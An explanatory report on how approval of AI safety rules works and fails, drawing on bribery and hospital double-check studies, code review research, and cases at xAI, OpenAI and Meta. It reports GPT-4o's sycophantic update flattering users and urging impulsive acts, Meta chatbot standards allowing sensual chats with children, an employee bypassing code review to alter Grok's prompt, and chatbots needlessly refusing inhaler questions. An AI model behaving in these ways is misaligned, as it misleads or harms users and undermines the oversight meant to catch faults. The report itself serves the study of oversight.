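Part of the reason may be that pairs kept their side of corrupt deals more often. A deal also failed when an official took the bribe and gave nothing in return, so the low figure for single officials partly reflects cheating the briber rather than honesty. Schikora argues that pairs better understood that returning favors would bring more bribes in later rounds. The same people stayed together for all ten rounds, so they had time to profit from this.

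Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch found a more favorable result when they required two bribers to agree before paying an official. The requirement made no difference in a single round, but it reduced bribes when the game was repeated. These bribers could not talk to each other, whereas Schikora's officials could. In *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, Horten (2018) tested whether this explained the different results.

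Her experiment, for a student seminar at the University of Passau, had 177 participants. A bribe succeeded only if both officials accepted it, and in half of the conditions they could chat for 30 seconds first. Individual officials accepted 50% of the bribes without the chat and 52% with it, but both accepted 25% without it and 41% with it. Two independent decisions at 50% would also produce 25%. With the chat, the two officials more often made the same choice, whether to accept or refuse, so requiring both to accept blocked fewer bribes even though individuals were hardly more willing to take them.

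This is a small study with weak incentives. Participants received snacks and drinks instead of cash, and the harm to society was a torn sheet of paper. Still, it shows how correlation between the approvers can weaken a second approval without making either approver noticeably worse.

Larger experiments give little evidence that a second person restrains selfishness. In *From Individual Choices to the 4-Eyes-Principle*, Bachler, Holzknecht and colleagues (2024) let students and finance professionals take any share of 16 other people's money. Students who decided alone took 69% on average, and professionals took 64%. Pairs, who had to agree on a figure by text chat, took about as much as individuals. Professional experience did not clearly reduce selfishness either, since the difference between professionals and students disappeared in most analyses once the researchers accounted for factors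 such as age and gender.

Conditions that make collusion difficult seem to matter more. *Trust and trustworthiness in the villain's dilemma* (Andrighetto, Angelovski and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which two people could cheat the experimenter together but also cheat each other. Partners often betrayed each other when they knew little about past behavior, and collusion worked better when everyone's record was public. This supports NIST's advice to rotate the people who share a duty, because a stranger is a riskier accomplice than a familiar colleague. Aarhus University's *Punishing the whole group not just the individual* describes an experiment published in 2026 in which groups were no more dishonest than individuals, most likely because their members could not communicate. Punishing the whole group reduced cheating more than punishing only individuals.

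An approver of AI rules usually needs to talk to the author, at least to ask what a clause means. The bribery results are a reason to worry about that conversation when both people gain from a lax rule, as two pharmacists on the same bonus plan would. Those results are weak evidence about whether a second person catches honest mistakes.

### Double-checking medicines in hospitals

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check a medicine before a patient receives it. In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019) found thirteen studies of this practice and rated only three as good. They concluded that there was insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces errors. None of the studies measured harm to patients.

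One good study followed nurses on the wards of a Finnish hospital as they gave 1,058 doses. Double-checked doses had 56% lower odds of an error, but nobody had assigned the checks at random. Another randomly assigned 43 pairs of nurses to one of two simulated cases containing deliberate mistakes. In the case that required a double check, 33% of pairs caught a wrong dose and 100% caught a wrong drug, compared with 9% and 54% in the other case. However, the case that required the check used insulin and the other used a different medicine, and nurses may be more careful with insulin. The difference for the wrong dose could also be due to chance.

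The largest trial covered 129,234 doses on three Australian wards for elderly patients. It recorded 2.1 errors per 1,000 doses with two nurses and 3.0 with one. But it relied on patients' charts and voluntary incident reports, and Koyama and colleagues note that errors generally affect 20% to 25% of doses. The trial therefore probably missed most errors, and having a second nurse could have changed how often nurses reported errors as well as how often they made them.

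*Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses*, a later review, says Koyama and colleagues found double-checking ineffective. Their actual conclusion was weaker, and it leaves open whether the problem is double-checking itself, the way nurses carry it out or the studies.

A larger observational study tried to distinguish independent double checks from the checks nurses actually did. In 2016, trained observers at a children's hospital in Sydney watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observations with the patients' records. Hospital policy required an independent check for 3,563 of the doses and told nurses not to share details of the medicine beforehand. Nurses followed that instruction for 36 of these doses, or 1%. For another 92.5%, a second nurse checked the medicine after the first had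 hinted at what to expect, which researchers call a primed check.

Among doses that the policy required nurses to double-check, the reviewer found 72 errors per 100 doses with a check and 71 per 100 without. After adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and wards, double-checking was associated with 11% lower odds of an error, but the data were compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to a 21% increase. Only 231 doses had gone without a complete check, so the comparison group was small. Each check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes, which added up to about 133 hours of nursing time a day across the hospital.

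The results of double-checking were better when it was optional. Nurses double-checked 416 of 1,577 such doses, and these had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 per 100 for the rest. After adjustment, the odds of an error were 29% lower for the double-checked doses. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask for a check, perhaps because they were unsure. A check that someone wants may get more attention than a required one. But nurses also asked for checks more often when they weren't multitasking, so they may have been working more carefully anyway.

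A double check can miss an error even when it covers the step that is wrong. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, an observational study, recorded 29 errors that nurses could still have caught at the double check. All 29 reached the simulated patient, including 14 where the nurses had checked the step containing the error.

### Independent checks in theory and in practice

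In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US patient safety organization, replies to Koyama and colleagues. It agrees that good studies are scarce but argues for continuing to use independent checks judiciously. The Sydney results are more compatible with that position than they may seem, because 36 independent checks are far too few to show whether independence reduces errors. Checks may also prevent rare disasters that a study of a few thousand doses would be unlikely to detect. A company could reasonably want a second approver for a rule about lethal doses even if the approver found nothing wrong in most years.

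The critics' best argument is that the Sydney hospital had already asked nurses to check independently. Its policy explained the procedure and included a flow chart, yet nurses almost never followed it. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of what helps and hinders the practice, lists frequent interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the obstacles. It also warns that a record of a completed check doesn't prove that the check was independent. A company that counts approvals in its software could likewise mistake them for independent reviews.

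Approving a rule is easier than checking a syringe in some ways and harder in others. An approver may see a few rules a week and have hours for each, while a nurse may have a few minutes in a noisy ward. But the nurse, like someone checking a payment, has a document to compare with, and the approver doesn't. Approvers also normally start from the author's draft, as software reviewers do, so it influences them from the start. To avoid this, the pharmacy could ask its safety lead to decide how the chatbot should answer the sixteen-year-old with asthma before showing her the proposed rule.

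## Does it matter who owns the policy and who can overrule its approvers?

The owner of a safety rule could be the company's product team, its legal or public policy staff, a safety team, or a risk department outside the business. The company also has to decide whose objection can stop a rule and who can overrule that objection.

The arguments for each policy owner depend mostly on what its staff know and what their employer rewards. Public failures at xAI, OpenAI and Meta provide evidence about parts of that reasoning.

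### Four possible owners

A product team sees the most conversations, so at the pharmacy, the chatbot team would be the first to notice that the dosing rule stops the chatbot from helping the sixteen-year-old with asthma. It could propose a fix the same afternoon. But companies tend to judge product teams by how many people use the product and how much they like it. Those measures reveal needless refusals quickly, but they reveal rare, serious harms late or never, because a customer who takes too many sleeping tablets on the chatbot's advice may have already given the answer a thumbs-up.

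Legal and public policy staff know what the law requires, what the company has promised and what would embarrass it. Their employer rewards them for avoiding lawsuits and scandals, so they care about harms that someone can trace back to the company. They have less reason to worry about refusals, which seldom lead to lawsuits. A rule's testers need awkward cases, but these staff may prefer not to write them down, since a court can make a company hand over its documents.

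A safety team knows how models fail and how users get around rules. It earns credit for preventing harm but little for helpful answers, so it may block too much. It often answers to the same executives as the product team, which limits how strongly it can argue for safety. It also tends to write many of the rules, which someone else then has to approve.

A separate risk department can have staff whose pay and careers don't depend on any product. It can also compare rules across the company and notice when one team accepts a danger that another refused. However, it knows the least about any single rule and relies on what the author tells it, so its authority may be mostly formal. If its managers reward complete paperwork, it may also approve a bad rule because the paperwork is complete.

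None of the four has both the best knowledge and the best incentives. A company can let the best-informed party own the policy and give a veto to someone who gains nothing from a lax rule, or it can let someone who gains nothing own the policy and require the product team to supply the facts. Some people object to both arrangements because they need two parties.

### The case against separation

Critics can argue that authors know the system best. The pharmacist who read the transcript about sleeping tablets understands why each word of the draft is there, while the approver sees only the text and perhaps some test results. So an approver who insists on changes may make the rule worse. This is a good reason to let the author do the rewriting, but a weaker reason to let the author approve the result, because someone who forgot about inhalers while writing a rule will probably forget them again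 while rereading it.

The second objection is delay. Companies use system prompts for quick repairs. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* cites Drew Breunig's review of the 17,000-word prompt for Anthropic's Claude, in which he found many "hotfixes" for problems that came up after release. One told Claude that Trump was president, because its training data ended in October 2024. A committee that met every two weeks to approve such lines would leave known faults in place for days. An emergency override helps with lethal doses, but not with the many faults too small to count as emergencies.

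If a lawyer, an engineer and an ethicist all approve a rule, each can later blame the others, and no one may be held accountable. A single person who both wrote and approved the rule has no one else to blame. Naming one policy owner reduces this problem only if that person has enough control over the rule to deserve the blame.

The four cases that follow show how approval can break down. They became public because users noticed strange answers, a reporter obtained a document, a state sued, or a company chose to explain itself. Outsiders rarely hear about it when an approver stops a bad rule or a lone author writes a good one, so the cases don't show how common these problems are or how companies that separate the roles compare with companies that don't.

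### xAI: a review that someone could bypass

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok. In February 2025, users found a new line in Grok's system prompt that instructed it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spreads misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said an employee thought the line would help and added it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation".

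Babuschkin said that Musk was not involved and that xAI removed the line as soon as people pointed it out. He also said the system was working as it should and that he was glad the company kept its prompts public. On this view, outside readers can do the approver's job after the fact. They did catch the line, but only once Grok was already using it.

Less than three months later, at about 3:15 in the morning on May 14, someone changed the prompt again. For several hours, Grok answered unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary, with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said in a statement quoted by Platformer that the change was unauthorized, broke the company's policies and "circumvented" its code review.

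The company promised three remedies, which Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* also lists. It would publish its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub so that the public could comment on every change, add checks so that employees couldn't change a prompt without review, and set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems miss. Of the three, only the review checks could stop a change before it reached users.

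By xAI's account, the company lacked a review that employees could not bypass. In February a single employee could put a new instruction into the live product, and in May a review existed but the software let someone go around it. Any colleague could have asked why a chatbot needed a prepared answer about South Africa. The objection that review causes delay is at its weakest here, because reading one new instruction would have taken a few minutes.

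That conclusion depends on xAI's version of events, and the company did not say who made the May change. Platformer points out that Musk often shares claims about violence against white South Africans. This shows why the missing name matters, though it isn't evidence that he ordered the change. An enforced review would probably have stopped an engineer acting alone. But if the instruction came from someone the reviewers could not refuse, they lacked the power to stop it, and adding another reviewer would have made little difference.

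### OpenAI: unease that could not stop a launch

OpenAI reviewed its April 25, 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, but still released a version that was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually detailed account of how an approval went wrong, although it comes from the company that made the mistake.

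The flattery came from a change in training. No written rule favored it, and the Model Spec explicitly discouraged it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The choice and weighting of these signals shape the model's behavior, much as a classifier's threshold determines what it blocks. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data.

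Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. An approver who examined the changes one at a time might reasonably have approved them all.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests of the combined model generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some experienced model designers who talked to the model said its behavior "felt" slightly off, while others were more concerned about its tone and style. Their hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy.

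OpenAI then had to decide whether a few subjective complaints from testers were reason enough to hold back an update that had done well in automated tests and user trials. It launched the update, and now says that was the wrong decision. The software developer Willison (2025) thinks the biggest mistake was letting those results overrule the testers.

The designers mainly lacked power. Safety tests could already block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. A designer's doubts about the model's personality did not carry the same authority. The designers only partly lacked competence, because they sensed a fault that the tests missed but could not say exactly what it was. A specific complaint, with examples of the model praising a reckless plan, would have been harder to overrule.

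OpenAI changed its approval rules afterwards. It committed to explicitly approving model behavior for each launch and to treating problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch. It said it would block launches based on indirect measures or testers' impressions, even when user trials look good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy and planned, in some cases, an extra trial phase for users who volunteer.

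These changes give the testers' evidence more weight, but OpenAI says only that "we" decided to launch, so outsiders can't tell whether the people who built the update also approved it. It is also unclear how often the new rule would block a harmless update. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024, and it doesn't report whether testers felt uneasy about any that turned out well. If testers usually feel uneasy about something, giving them a veto would delay most launches.

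The repair partly supports the critics of separation. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, staff edited the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous model, a process that took about 24 hours. If only a committee could have changed the prompt, users would have had the worst version for longer.

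The bad instruction at xAI got in by the same quick route. A company could reconcile the two cases by letting a single engineer restore a previously approved version or add a temporary restriction, while requiring a second person to approve any other new instruction.

### Meta: four kinds of approver and a 200-page document

Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, approved the company's "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document, more than 200 pages long, defined which chatbot behavior staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's AI products. Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025) made it public on August 14, 2025.

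The standards permitted a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". They also gave sample compliments on a child's body, including some for an eight-year-old, according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carries the agency's findings. They did forbid describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Other passages allowed false medical information and arguments that demeaned people because of their race.

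Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages on children "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. Stone also admitted that the company had enforced its ban on such conversations inconsistently. According to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*, a Meta representative separately said the passages were hypotheticals, not actual policy.

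The passages can do harm even if they are labeled hypothetical. Examples are often the most influential part of a written rule, because a contractor judging a doubtful answer will look for the closest example and follow it. If the examples contradicted a policy elsewhere, the staff who trained the chatbots had two rules and no obvious way to know which one to follow.

The passages are also unlikely to be a drafting mistake. Whoever wrote them distinguished compliments from sexual desirability and tied the distinction to an age. The document is just as specific elsewhere. It has separate entries for three sexualized requests about the singer Taylor Swift, and it suggests answering one of them with a picture of her holding an enormous fish. The writers evidently thought about individual cases, so the approvers either accepted the examples or did not notice them.

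If the approvers didn't notice the examples, they lacked attention. Reading 200 pages at three minutes a page takes ten hours, before any discussion, and a lawyer with a day to spare might reasonably read the parts about law and trust colleagues with the rest. If the approvers read the examples and approved them, they lacked competence, or at least sound judgment about children. Reuters doesn't list child-safety specialists among the approvers, although some may have been part of the public policy staff. Meta hasn't published enough about the review to show which happened.

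This case best illustrates the objection that a shared signature leaves no one answerable. Staff from several departments approved the text, and when it became public the company disowned the passages without saying who had written them, who had read them or who should have caught them. A fifth signature would probably not have helped, but making one named person responsible for every example involving a child might have.

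### The New Mexico filings: objections from people without a veto

Some Meta staff had objected to similar products long before the standards became public. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023 over harm to children on its platforms. A January 2026 court filing in the case made public internal messages about the AI companions that Meta released in early 2024. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes the messages and the state's allegation that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", rejected its safety staff's recommendations.

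In January 2024, Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not think the company could defend marketing romantic AI characters under the age of 18 to adults. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block them. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, feared that sexual conversations might become teenagers' main use of the companions. He asked whether Meta wanted its products to be known for that, and mentioned the backlash that would follow. His concern about reputation led him to much the same position as the safety staff.

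Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, seems to have agreed with part of this. According to a February 2024 message, he thought adults shouldn't be able to use under-18 characters for romance, and companions shouldn't have explicit conversations with younger teenagers, at least. But according to a summary of a February 20 meeting, he wanted the rules to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to emphasize choice and "non-censorship". In March, two employees wrote that he had rejected parental controls. One of them said staff had pushed hard for a way to turn the chatbots off, but "GenAI leadership pushed back stating Mark decision".

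Meta denies the state's account. Stone accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking documents to paint a flawed and inaccurate picture", and said even these documents show Zuckerberg ordering that explicit companions be unavailable to younger users. The documents cited in the filing include nothing Zuckerberg wrote, so his decisions are known only through other people's summaries, some from employees who disagreed with him.

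If those summaries are accurate, the safety staff understood the risk and raised it around the time of release, so the main problem was their lack of power. A chief executive who overrules them isn't necessarily wrong, since safety staff can be too cautious and somebody has to settle the dispute. But the phrase "Mark decision" suggests a weakness in how Meta settled this one. The employee's message relies on GenAI leadership's account of the decision, and anyone who can say that the chief executive has decided can, in practice, use his authority. If Meta had required him to overrule an objection in writing, with reasons, both the staff and the court would have known what he had decided.

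Damon McCoy, a New York University professor and expert witness for New Mexico, also cited internal Meta tests in which the chatbots broke the company's content policies up to 67% of the time, according to NYU's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*. That was the worst result, not the average, and the headline of Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026) indicates that Meta had not released the product. The figure therefore doesn't show how often teenagers met such answers in public chatbots. It does suggest that Meta could measure whether a chatbot followed its rules, which gives an approver better evidence than the wording of those rules.

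In January 2026, Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built parental controls. Engadget notes that Zuckerberg had allegedly rejected these controls almost two years earlier.

### What the trial decided

On March 24, 2026, a jury found that Meta had misled users about the safety of its platforms. It counted 75,000 violations of state consumer protection law and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, for a total of $375 million. The state had sought roughly $2.1 billion, according to Fox Business' *Meta ordered to pay $375M after jury finds platform enabled child predators* (2026).

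In August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta had also created a public nuisance. He ordered it to pay $567 million into a fund for teenagers' mental health and to follow a list of safety measures for five years, according to KSL's *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico*. Meta said it would appeal. The two sums together are less than two days of Meta's 2025 revenue, which Fortune (2026) puts at $201 billion. A legal department that weighed only the expected penalty might not have pushed hard for stricter rules.

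The outcome doesn't settle whether Zuckerberg overruled his staff. The jury considered what Meta had told the public, and the judge's passages on chatbots deal with foreseeable misuse. In the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), the judge remarks that Meta spent much of the trial explaining how teenagers evade its safety tools, yet "expressed exasperated surprise" that teenagers did not use its chatbots as instructed. He ordered Meta to prevent users under 18 from having romantic or sexualized conversations with the chatbots, and adults from simulating such conversations with a minor. According to Huamani and Schuettler's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026), the order covers only New Mexico and sets no deadline for the changes.

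The judge also had to decide who outside Meta should be able to overrule it. New Mexico asked for a child safety monitor, and he refused because the state had not made clear what the monitor would measure or by what standard. He compared Meta to a factory, and the harm to children to its pollution. An ordinary monitor measures known pollutants against a fixed limit, he wrote, but this one would choose the pollutants, set the limits and perhaps decide what the factory should make. One person would then have written the rules, approved them and audited the results. Instead, the judge wrote requirements he considered objective and left the state free to return to court if Meta breaks them.

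He did give the state a veto over some texts. Meta must submit its new warning banner and the information screens for new teenage users to the state for "review, possible edits, and approval". This adds an approver with no stake in Meta's revenue, but an official who edits a screen before approving it is also one of its authors.

Another kind of veto applies only to changes that loosen the rules. Meta may strengthen its protections for teenagers whenever it likes, but for five years it needs the state's written agreement or a court order to weaken the minimum standards. This suits a company with a financial reason to loosen its rules, and it doesn't delay urgent restrictions. It also makes excessive caution harder to correct. If the pharmacy adopted this arrangement, its chatbot team could block every question about inhalers in an afternoon, but would need someone else's permission to start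 answering them again.

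## What does code review show about checking work one did not write?

Programmers approve one another's code, and researchers have studied how well they do it. Code review is closer to approving a safety rule than a bank's payment check or a nurse's double check is, because the reviewer must judge whether something new is right, without an invoice or prescription to compare it with. Some safety rules also go through code review, because engineers can store a system prompt or a threshold alongside the code. The check that someone circumvented at xAI in May 2025 was a code review.

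### How a change gets approved

Google has required code review since early in its history, and Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018) describe the steps in *Modern Code Review*. The author edits code, looks over the differences between the old and new versions, and sends the change to one or more reviewers. The reviewers comment on particular lines, and the author revises the code or replies. Software also runs automatic checks and shows everyone the results. Once the author has dealt with the comments, a reviewer marks the change "LGTM" ("looks good to me"), and the author can add it to the company's shared code.

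Parts of the code have named owners, and a change needs an owner's approval. An author who owns the files already meets that requirement, but usually still needs a colleague's approval.

Code review at Google is fast. The median change alters 24 lines, the median review takes less than four hours, and fewer than a quarter of changes have more than one reviewer. Developers spend about three hours a week reviewing. Review therefore need not cause the long delays that critics of separation fear, at least when changes are much smaller than the 200 pages Meta's approvers had to read. Google strongly encourages small changes, partly because earlier research found that reviewers make fewer useful comments as a change grows.

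Approval also gives reviewers power over their coworkers. Sadowski and colleagues interviewed Google employees, some of whom described reviewers who dragged out a review or withheld approval to make someone change their behavior.

### What reviewers find

The early employee who introduced code review at Google told researchers that its main purpose was to make programmers write code that others could understand. Finding bugs was welcome but secondary. When the researchers surveyed 44 engineers about a change that colleagues had recently reviewed, all 44 considered code review at Google valuable, but only two said the comments had found a bug. The sample is small, and many of the changes may have had no bug to find.

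Code review at Microsoft found fewer defects than programmers there expected. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) surveyed 873 of the company's programmers, and 44% ranked finding defects as their top reason for reviewing. They then classified 570 comments from real reviews. Only 78 comments, or 14%, were about defects, and most of those were about small logic errors, such as a special case the programmer had forgotten. Five were about security. Suggestions for tidier or more readable code were twice as common as comments on defects. One senior developer had often seen reviewers comment on formatting and miss security problems in the same code.

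Reviewers told Bacchelli and Bird that their main difficulty was understanding the change, especially the reason for it. In the survey, 91% said unfamiliar files took them longer to review. 82% said reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, which they mostly described as deeper and more detailed. Written descriptions often did not explain enough, so reviewers sometimes asked the author in person.

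A count of comments can't show how many defects the reviewers missed, or how many the authors had fixed before asking for a review. But the explanation fits the pharmacy well. An approver who doesn't know why the pharmacist drafted the dosing rule can still improve its grammar, leave comments and sign it.

### Does reviewed code have fewer defects later?

*The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2014) studied four releases of three open-source projects: Qt, a framework for building applications, and VTK and ITK, which process images. For each component, it compared the share of changes that were reviewed with the number of defects that developers fixed in the six months after release. Components with a larger share of reviewed changes tended to have fewer defects, but the link was statistically significant in only two of the four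 releases.

The researchers also estimated that a typical component in Qt 5.0 had up to five additional defects if authors alone had approved at least 84% of their own changes to it. They rounded fractions of a defect up, so the unrounded estimate may be lower. They found no significant link between self-approval and defects in Qt 5.1 or ITK, and had too little data to test for one in VTK. Approval without any discussion was linked to more defects in all three releases they could test. A follow-up by McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2015), *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices*, found that reviewers' expertise also mattered.

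These results are correlations, because nobody assigned components to careful or careless review at random. Qt's serial port code had many defects and few reviewed changes, but much of it came from an experimental area with lax reviewing policies. New, experimental code might have had more defects even with strict review. Developers also rarely discussed changes to the code that kept Qt compatible with its previous version, perhaps because the team had turned to newer features, in which case they may also have tested that code less.

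McIntosh and colleagues controlled for several such differences, including a component's size, its earlier defects and its number of occasional contributors. These adjustments made a large difference to the results for Qt. Their counts imply that 11% of fully reviewed components in Qt 5.1 had a later defect, compared with 35% of the others. In Qt 5.0 the shares were much closer, at 18% and 23%. After the adjustments, however, review coverage was significantly linked to defects in Qt 5.0 but not in Qt 5.1. A company could therefore cite whichever release supports the policy it already prefers.

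### Experiments with planted flaws

Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by planting a flaw and counting how many reviewers find it. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) recruited 146 people, most of them working software developers, to review about 140 lines of code for managing employees' vacations. The researchers did not mention security. Both versions of the code failed to check what users typed.

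One version was open to SQL injection, an attack in which someone types a database command where the program expects ordinary text. Programmers learn about this attack from textbooks, and 52 of the version's 80 reviewers found the flaw. The other version accepted negative numbers, which an employee could exploit. This flaw has the same cause and is as easy to fix, but no famous attack is associated with it, and only 14 of 66 reviewers found it.

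The researchers then told the participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Another 13 found the SQL injection and 7 found the problem with negative numbers. The remaining 60, or 41% of all participants, never found the flaw in their version, and 45 of them had the version with negative numbers. Some mistook an ordinary bug, which the researchers had also planted, for the vulnerability.

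Reviewers seem to have recognized a familiar danger much more easily than they worked out an unfamiliar one. Approvers of the dosing rule may likewise check for the familiar danger of overdoses but miss the harm in refusing to discuss an inhaler.

The 2021 experiment had no group that looked again without a warning, so a second look alone might explain some of the improvement. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by randomly assigning 150 developers to four sets of instructions before their only review. The code, which registered website users, had two flaws. It could write a user's unencrypted password to an error log, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break.

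| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found the outdated method |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Look for security problems, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Look for security problems, with a 7-item checklist tailored to the code | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

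Asking reviewers to look for security problems made a large difference, but adding a checklist had no significant further effect, even though both checklists had items that pointed to the flaws. The groups were small, so the study could have missed a modest benefit, and a few participants ignored the checklist or read it only after their review.

Changing the instructions also helped far more than adding reviewers could have. If each reviewer has a 3% chance of noticing the password, two independent reviewers have a 6% chance. It would take about twenty to match one reviewer who knows to look for security problems. The 3% comes from one reviewer out of 33, so the exact number means little, but a company that responds to a missed fault by adding another reviewer may be choosing the weaker remedy.

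One reviewer who had no security instructions said they would assume there was "some separate security assessment", although none existed. Economists expect people to reduce their effort in this way when they know that someone else is checking.

The experiments leave two questions open. The code in *Less is More* had no other known faults, so the researchers could not tell whether people who concentrated on security became worse at noticing other problems. An approver told to look for harmful answers might likewise pay less attention to needless refusals. The researchers also measured only how much reviewers miss in code they did not write. Authors checking the same code might have missed more.

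### How prompts change in code repositories

Developers who build products on language models often keep their prompts in a repository, which records every version of a project's files. In *Prompting in the Wild*, Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues (2024) traced 1,262 changes to prompts in 243 public repositories up to August 2024. Developers mostly added or modified instructions, usually while building new features. Some changes made a prompt contradict itself, and others did not change the model's answers as intended.

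Programmers normally attach a short message to each change they save. These messages documented only 21.9% of the prompt changes, and some were just "Update prompts" or "Tweak prompts". In a more useful one, the developer explained that they had modified a prompt so the model would more reliably produce questions in the correct format.

Microsoft's reviewers had a lot of trouble understanding why colleagues had changed something, so missing explanations are a particular problem for approvers. Suppose an engineer deletes the words "or appears to be" from the pharmacy's dosing rule and describes the change as "Tweak prompts". The approver can see which words are gone but not whether the engineer was correcting a mistake, responding to complaints or shortening the text to save money.

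The figure may exaggerate how little developers explain, since they could have recorded their reasons in a review discussion or elsewhere. It also covers prompts for many purposes, such as finding a data set through a web search. Developers may write fuller notes when they change a safety rule, but the study does not separate those changes from the rest.

### Approving changes written by AI

Code reviewers increasingly have to judge code written by AI. In open-source projects, it usually arrives as a pull request, which is a proposal to merge a change. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries the same questions about pull requests by people and by AI. About 65% said they initially trusted the AI-written ones less, and 61% said they required more evidence before approving them.

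Reviewers also relied on different evidence for AI-written changes than for a colleague's. For a colleague's change, 41% said that tests of the risky behavior most often persuaded them they had checked enough, while 29% relied on their own reasoning through the critical cases. For AI-written changes, 24% relied on tests and 55% on their own reasoning. Even so, more reviewers ran or inspected tests for AI-written code than for a colleague's. Some worried that tests written by an AI were shallow or missed the risky behavior.

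If they could not verify part of a change in the time available, 19% of respondents would block a colleague's pull request, and 44% would block one written by AI. Unclear ownership was a common reason to stop reviewing AI-written code and ask for more information. Reviewers can usually ask a human author what a line is for, but the person who submits AI-written code may not know.

People's survey answers may not match how they review a long queue of changes. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept revisions labeled as human or AI work. The label had no detectable effect on their decisions, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. Rahman and colleagues also describe a smaller laboratory study in which 28 students checked code more thoroughly when they knew that a language model had written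 it. Knowing the source of code may therefore make reviewers more careful, but a company can't rely on this effect.

AI also makes drafting a change much less work than approving it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) uses the same survey to examine who takes on the work of review. Respondents were willing to review an AI-written change if it was limited in scope, explained its purpose, came with evidence beyond automated tests, and had a person who would answer questions and look after the code later. The paper also cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

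The same imbalance could arise with safety rules. A pharmacist can get thirty new clauses about medicines from a language model within a minute, but the clinical safety lead still needs to think about each one. If she has no more time than before, more of the real authority will pass to whoever prompted the model.

### How well AI reviewers do

A company might try to solve this problem by having AI do the reviewing. Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues examined 3,109 pull requests from public repositories that contain AI-generated code in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026). They compared pull requests that received comments only from AI review agents with those that received comments only from people, excluding any in which a reviewer had formally approved the change or requested revisions. Projects merged 45.2% of the 281 pull requests in the AI-only group and 68.4% of the 1,176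 in the human-only group.

This gap doesn't show that the agents reviewed badly. People may have ignored pull requests they considered unimportant or hopeless, leaving an agent as the only commenter. The agents could not approve pull requests, so one that no person cared about was unlikely to be merged, however good the agent's comments were. Merging is also a doubtful measure of review quality, because a good reviewer sometimes gets a bad change rejected.

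Chowdhury and colleagues attribute part of the difference to noisy comments. They examined the 98 pull requests that projects had closed without merging after AI-only review, and counted comments about problems such as crashes, security holes, slow performance or code that would be hard to maintain. In 60% of these pull requests, no more than 30% of the comments raised such problems. But they did not make the same count for merged pull requests, so it is unclear whether noise affected which ones were merged. Human comments might not score well either, since only 14% of those at Microsoft concerned defects.

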